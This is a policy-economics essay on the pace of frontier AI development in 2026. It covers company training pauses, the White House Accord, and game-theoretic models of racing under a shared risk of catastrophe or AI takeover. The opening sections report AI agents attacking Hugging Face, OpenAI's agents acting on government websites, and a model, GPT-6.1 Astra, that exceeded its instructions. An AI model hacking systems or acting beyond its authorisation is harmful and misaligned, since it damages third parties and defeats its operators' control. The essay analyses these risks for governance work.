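OpenAI was the first to halt training after the July attack. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also stopped some internal use of its frontier models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) cites two reasons: the attack and early signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI said the stricter security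 had caused significant costs and delays to its research. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's acceleration.

OpenAI paused training a second time in late September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' behaviour on US government websites. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it might have to stop again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that it resumed on October 1 after cutting off its frontier models' internet access during training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

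OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI lost a product it had planned to sell, but it stayed in the race, since it resumed training and using frontier models internally three days later.

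Anthropic had already held back a model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay began in the same month as the policy change and before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused it.

On November 30, Amodei announced a second delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers need to slow down. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and barred each newly trained frontier model from helping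 to develop its successors for 14 days. The company said no accident had caused the delay.

Anthropic is using the time to move engineers to safety and security work and protect its models from theft. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time. If Amodei isn't satisfied with the progress on security by January, the delay will continue.

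A few hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Reports from the following days don't mention them announcing a matching delay. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had presumably trained them earlier, so the releases don't show how fast it was training new ones.

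### Could a rival have seen Anthropic slow down?

Anthropic mentioned the delay in its prospectus on October 26, five weeks before Amodei's essay, writing that it had "recently" decided to postpone pretraining by more than a month. A competitor that read the prospectus learned of the delay fairly quickly, but couldn't check the dates because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or would see training begin.

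Tech Trenches makes this objection but still argues that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the announcement more credible than an ordinary press release, but a rival can't tell from it how much capability research continued in the meantime, or whether the 14-day rule makes much difference. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

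The evaluators could answer some of these questions. By December, however, Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access they had promised. He thinks protecting trade secrets makes such access expensive and awkward. Evaluators may still shorten the detection lag if they can confirm that a run has not started, since a rival needs to know only the run's date, not its method.

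Trust is harder to establish, because an evaluator can report that a company has stopped but can't guarantee that it would stop if a rival did. At present, the best evidence of whether it would is how companies have responded to rivals' moves. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within days, but letting evaluators in doesn't require a company to slow down.

### Did the warning shots slow the race?

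Tan predicts that warning shots, accidents that reveal the danger without destroying anyone, will not slow the race. This is because the preemption threshold in his model rises only from 12.5 to 16.7 if an accident convinces both developers that the risk of catastrophe is 40% instead of 20%. The threshold for a developer that ignored preemption and waited to break even would rise from 262.5 to 683.

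The pauses of 2026 were all unilateral. OpenAI stopped training twice and shelved a model without asking its rivals to do the same, and Anthropic delayed its training while saying that only a law could ensure wide compliance. These pauses count against a strict reading of the prediction, that no developer would accept a delay after an accident. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the race as a whole will not slow.

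OpenAI's two pauses followed accidents with its own systems. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces investigations and lawsuits, and may lose control of its own network. The company itself bears these harms, so they don't cancel in Tan's comparison. OpenAI could have had good reason to stop for two weeks even if it cared nothing about a shared catastrophe. Both pauses were short, and Astra reached its first customers on September 3.

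OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to reconcile with the prediction. Competitors were still releasing models, so fear of preemption should have prevented the delay. But the model did not reliably stay within its instructions, and releasing it might have harmed OpenAI's customers and reputation. If the company also thought that leadership depended more on internal research than on sales, withholding the model set it back less in the race than it appears.

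Anthropic's November delay comes closest to a counterexample. Amodei had named a competitor's accident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and the delay affects training, where a research lead would begin. Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as the shares rose by about 7% on the day, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Part of the security work protects Anthropic's models from theft, which also helps the company keep its lead.

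Developers therefore do sometimes slow unilaterally for a few weeks, at least if they have had accidents or are near the front. By early December 2026, there was no sign that one developer's delay had led another to delay its training. If Google, Meta or OpenAI postpones a run after learning of Anthropic's delay, that would be strong evidence against Tan's prediction and for the kind of response Fudenberg and Koh describe. If they use the six weeks to get ahead and Anthropic then shortens its next delay, Tan's prediction will look much better.

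### Where the model does not fit

None of these companies stopped for good. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms are guaranteed to stop by the upper bound only if stops are permanent. If a firm can start again, its rival has to take that possibility into account. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could keep a race going beyond the upper bound. The same threats could also keep both firms well below it, if each knew that breaking the truce would restart the race. They leave the case of reversible stops, which is the one developers face, to later work.

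They also study two firms, but their argument for the upper bound extends to any number if everyone sees every stop at once, because each stop leaves one fewer firm in the race until the last has no rivals left. Doubt about rivals is a bigger problem in a larger group, since a single firm that never stops is enough to keep the hazard going. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all five are willing is only 59%.

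The danger in the model also comes only from developing new technology, so it disappears when the last firm stops. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had already built. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a hazard that persists after everybody has stopped. A firm then faces the existing danger whatever it does, so only the increase matters, and it stops when

g ≤ λ′/(r + λ),

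where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises as technology advances.

In the contest for market shares, the right-hand side of this rule is always below 0.4. The gain for two level firms with a contest weight of 1 is 0.8, so the condition is never met and the upper bound of 3.47 disappears. Under this rule, a severe but constant hazard doesn't deter anyone. Adding the same amount of danger at every level of technology even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect a catastrophe have less to lose. Whether danger deters firms therefore depends partly on how much of it would remain if everyone stopped.

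*Racing to Ruin* also leaves out safety work. It fixes the hazard at each level of technology, so firms can only choose how far to go. Amodei rejects this and argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers build and test their systems. If he is right, a delay can make the next step safer even when nobody else slows down. Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, fits this view better because firms can advance only as fast as safety research does, without stopping. Anthropic's delay makes sense in that model if six weeks of work on security and alignment reduces the danger of the next training run.

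## How much of the hurry comes from the prize, and how much from the shared risk?

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it gave up some of its chance to lead, while much of any safety gain went to others. Either fact could explain why developers usually hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published the same month, Gan models both causes and removes them one at a time to see how much slower and safer the race becomes.

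The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do all of a company's coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. Three identical developers each double their computing power every six months. Each developer puts 5% of its compute into safety research, makes a one-time choice of what share to put into making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. Putting a larger share into capabilities ends the takeoff period sooner.

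Until then, each developer's work creates hazard, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three own. Each month of safety research removes about 8% of the remaining hazard. If there is no catastrophe, each developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. Arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

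### What a month of delay is worth

The hazard adds up over the takeoff period to a total H, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If all three developers spend half their compute on research, they finish in 18 months, H is about 1.39, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%.

The value of a month of delay, V, is how much H falls if everybody arrives a month later. The extra month gives safety research more time, which lowers H by about 0.108 at this speed, but it also adds a month of living with dangerous systems, which raises H by about 0.026. V is therefore about 0.0825, or 8.25% a month, which is enough to raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25% to about 27%.

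From the racing pace down to the slowest pace considered here, V shrinks as the developers slow down, because less hazard is left to remove. At some point the benefit of another month of delay no longer outweighs what is lost by waiting, and that point depends on which losses the decision-maker counts.

### Three reasons to hurry

One reason is discounting, and Gan assumes that a payoff loses 0.25% of its value for each month it is late. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer, this is the only loss from delay, because one of them wins the prize at any pace. The rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff therefore adds delay until V falls to 0.25%.

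A developer that decides alone also ignores the risk it imposes on its rivals. If it delays by a month and the others don't, total hazard falls by only a third of V, but the developer pays the full 0.25%. It therefore delays only while V is above 0.75%. (Under the cancellation effect described earlier, the shared loss dropped out completely. Here a third of it still counts, because a developer that slows down makes its own part of the danger smaller.)

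The contest for the prize gives a developer a much stronger reason to hurry. A month's lead raises its chance of winning by 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B on a prize of 3B, or 2.5% of its expected stake of 2B. With discounting included, a developer that delays a month loses 2.75% of that stake. It still gets back only a third of V, so it delays only while V is above 8.25%.

For N developers, with discount rate r and contest strength κ, the race settles where

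V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here π is the prize's share of everything at stake, which is one half in the example, and κ is 0.075 a month. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both causes of the hurry.

| Situation | Developers delay while V is above | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Race, but each developer counts the harm to all three | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
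| No reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months in the race, 55 months without the contest and 69 months under the common rule. Over 69 months, repeated doubling multiplies compute by about 2,900, so even a research share of 0.06% ends up using more compute than the developers' whole stock at the start. Gan takes this growth as given, although investors might not pay for it if models improved very slowly for several years.

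A common rule would also achieve much less if it could not last that long. If it can delay arrival by at most 12 months, perhaps because a foreign rival would otherwise catch up, the best research share is 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

### Why the order of removal matters

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%, a drop of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12%, which accounts for 63 of those points, or 91% of the drop. If the developers first start counting the harm to each other, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39%. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the drop.

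The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. Ignoring the rivals' losses triples the V at which a developer stops delaying, whatever it gains from speed. This raises the cut-off from 0.25% to 0.75% without a contest, and from 2.75% to 8.25% with one. Of the 69 points, the contest would produce 27 by itself and ignoring the rivals' losses would produce 6. The other 36 appear only when both causes are present. The contest's share is 91% if it includes these 36 points and 39% if it doesn't.

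Gan repeats the exercise for a race that carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest closes 69% of the gap between the race and the common rule if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%. About half of the gap comes from the two causes acting together. On average, ignoring the risk to others now matters slightly more than the prize.

### Where the inputs come from

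Most of the scenario comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 regulatory proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The proposal's example has three companies, a takeoff lasting a year and a half, and a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed, which careful regulation lowers to about 40%. The group calls itself "highly uncertain" about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offers the numbers as an illustration.

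Gan uses the 40% slightly differently, as the risk that remains if developers pause for 12 months at the start and continue their safety research. That number largely determines how productive safety research is in the model. The 50% research share is also an assumption.

Gan chooses how decisive the contest is, rather than measuring it, so that developers spend the assumed 50% of their compute on research. V is then 8.25%. Discounting and developers' disregard for the risk to others explain 0.75 percentage points of that, so the contest has to supply the other 7.5. If the contest is half as decisive, developers spend 8% of their compute on research and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If it is twice as decisive, they spend 95%, which leaves nothing for customers, and the chance is 81%. The short leads and shared revenues of 2026 don't settle which of these three cases is closest to reality,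 because the prize in the model comes at the end of the takeoff period.

The case with a 25% chance of catastrophe shows how much depends on this fit. A month of delay is worth only about 1.7% at the racing speed, so the contest has to supply only about 1%. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the main case. The market is the same in both cases, and the multiplier differs because the contest is adjusted to keep the race at the same speed when the assumed danger changes.

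The model cannot be fitted if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. At a risk of 10%, V is 0.63% at the racing speed, below the 0.75% at which developers stop delaying even without a contest. They would therefore spend more than half their compute on research even if there were no prize for arriving early. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, though estimates for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than for AI in general. The model assumes that developers know the true risk. If a real developer believes the risk is 10%, its optimism is enough to explain its speed.

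The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. With a nine-month takeoff, the same total danger is spread over half the time, so each extra month near a dangerous system adds more risk. A developer whose rivals spend 50% on research would then do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can, and no contest strength makes 50% a stable choice. If Gan keeps the original contest strength, the developers spend 95% on research. A takeoff this short is plausible, because the median forecasts that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project run from 9 to 18 months.

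Gan also finds no contest strength that supports the 50% share if safety research works less well, so that a year's pause would leave a risk above about 49%. But the main results hold with a longer takeoff of 36 months. The common rule then lowers the risk from 75% to 4%, and the contest accounts for an average of 69% of the gap.

### More developers

Gan finds that each developer races harder when there are more developers. The table's figure for what a single developer loses by delaying a month follows from Gan's formula.

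| Developers | Cost of a month's delay to one of them | Developers delay while V is above | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 95% | 81% |

What a developer loses by delaying hardly changes with the number of developers. An extra rival gives the winner more competitors to take customers from, but lowers each developer's chance of winning. The race speeds up with more developers because Gan divides a fixed total hazard among them. With five developers, one that slows down removes only a fifth of the danger, so it has less reason to slow down.

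In Polborn's 2025 model, more competitors make the safest stable outcome safer. The gain from a small advantage depends on the number of players in the same way as in Gan's contest. The difference is that a player that loosens its limits beyond everyone else's faces all of the extra danger, however many rivals it has.

Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. Adding a fourth or fifth developer then no longer makes the others speed up, although the total risk still rises because there are more sources of danger. The claim that each developer races harder when more join therefore depends more on an assumption about the technology than on competition.

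Adding firms also makes the race riskier in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but the firms in that model split a fixed pool of resources, whereas each new developer in Gan's model adds its own compute. A merger in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would therefore make the race safer without removing any chips from the industry.

They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer or more dangerous depending on the size of the market. With few competitors, extra resources may improve safety. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. When there are few competitors, limiting compute alone could backfire by leaving firms too little to spend on safety. Gan's main model can't test this, because it fixes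 the share of compute that goes to safety.

### If one developer slows down, or all of them publish

In Gan's model, if one developer alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the one the common rule would achieve.

The cautious developer's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff drops by about a fifth, even though the chance of survival improves, whereas a common rule would more than triple the payoff of all three developers. The rivals slow down somewhat because each now has nearly an even chance of the prize, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe and slightly less to gain from an extra month's lead. If the prize were smaller, they might speed up in response to mild restraint.

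A credible promise of caution can help the party that makes it in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but in Gan's main case rivals respond much too weakly for it to help.

Publication works far better than one developer's restraint. If every developer immediately published its capability findings, all of them would work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead. A developer that slowed down would delay its rivals by as much as itself, so it would lose no ground. It would also weigh a third of the reduction in hazard against a third of a month's delay, as it would under the common rule. Both causes of haste would disappear, and developers would choose the same pace as if they had coordinated.

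Gan presents this as an ideal case. If publication lags, whoever made a finding has a head start until it comes out. Developers can also keep some of their research private, and published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

The AI Futures Project suggests a narrower use of publication, in which companies spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models' capabilities would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. That could spare regulators the difficult job of telling safety research from capability research.

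### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company to monitor its models during training and use, especially for hacking ability and for biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a committee of the company's board oversees the results.

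The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text as saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now the accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on the pace of research. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

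Under the text of the voluntary AI accord, each company mostly polices itself, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A company doesn't have to publish its audit results, so a rival would learn little about whether it had slowed down.

On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to have its board committee meet by then. None of these milestones concerns speed. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*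 (2026), the task force has 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report should come in about February.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before, but that it could make the race safer by increasing safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The developers would undo part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which again leaves no compute for customers. No real company would do that. The developers in the model do because their payoff ignores revenue from customers during the takeoff period. With the same safety share, a common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

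Audits might also make safety research more productive. If it became 25% more productive and the developers kept their pace, the risk would fall to 63%. In the model, however, the developers speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%.

The accord could slow a developer in a way Gan's model leaves out, because the board committee must make sure the company fixes the faults its auditors find, which can take time. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns the day before the signing, without such a committee. If auditors' findings delay a training run or release in 2027, the accord will have affected speed after all.

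A common rule would have to bind every company's pace directly. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Another would let models help with AI research only once they are at least nine months old, whereas Anthropic set itself a 14-day minimum in November. Competitors that agreed on such limits without a law might face antitrust trouble. Gan notes that even the accord's meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

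### Waiting for news

Gan's developers know from the beginning how dangerous the technology is and how well safety research works, so they learn nothing while they wait, unlike the firms in the option games of the first section. They delay only to give safety research more time.

A model with fixed research shares leaves out the value of being able to change course. Suppose a system is worth 100 if it is safe and −200 if it causes a catastrophe, and the risk today is 40%. A year of safety research has an even chance of cutting the risk to 10%, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Deploying today is worth −20. If a developer commits now to deploying in a year, it faces an average risk of 25%, so its plan is worth 25. If it can see the research results before it decides, it deploys only after a success, and the plan is worth 35. A model with fixed research shares can capture the improvement from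 −20 to 25, but not the extra 10.

That extra value could be large in Gan's scenario. The best common research share is 1.96% if safety research is twice as productive as Gan assumes, and 0.01% if it is three quarters as productive. Nobody knows in advance how productive it will be, so a rule that fixed one share for several years could be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares two kinds of promise when the productivity of safety research is unknown. A deadline fixes the date but leaves the risk dependent on how well safety research works, while a ceiling on monthly hazard limits the risk but leaves the delay uncertain. If safety research turns out to work well, even a strict ceiling causes little delay.

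The AI Futures Project also prefers a limit on risk, such as 1% a month, to a constant research share, if competent outside assessors can judge the risk. A constant share adds most of the extra time early in the takeoff period, when models are less capable. The group would rather have that time near the end, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research.

### Reacting to rivals

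The developers in Gan's model also can't respond to their rivals during the race. Each keeps the research share it chose at the start, whether a competitor pulls ahead or slows down. Gan therefore finds that a voluntary promise to keep to the common rule's pace would not hold, because each developer would gain by breaking it and its rivals could not respond.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to each other's progress. In one pattern, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed. The leader moves a distance of its choosing ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, they race if they are too far ahead of safety research and pause otherwise.

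These responses can sustain restraint without a law. But a firm far ahead of safety research has less reason to stop than one that has just passed it, because each further step adds no more hazard than the one before, and may add less. Faster safety research doesn't guarantee restraint either. Fudenberg and Koh find that an equilibrium in which both firms race can exist even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.
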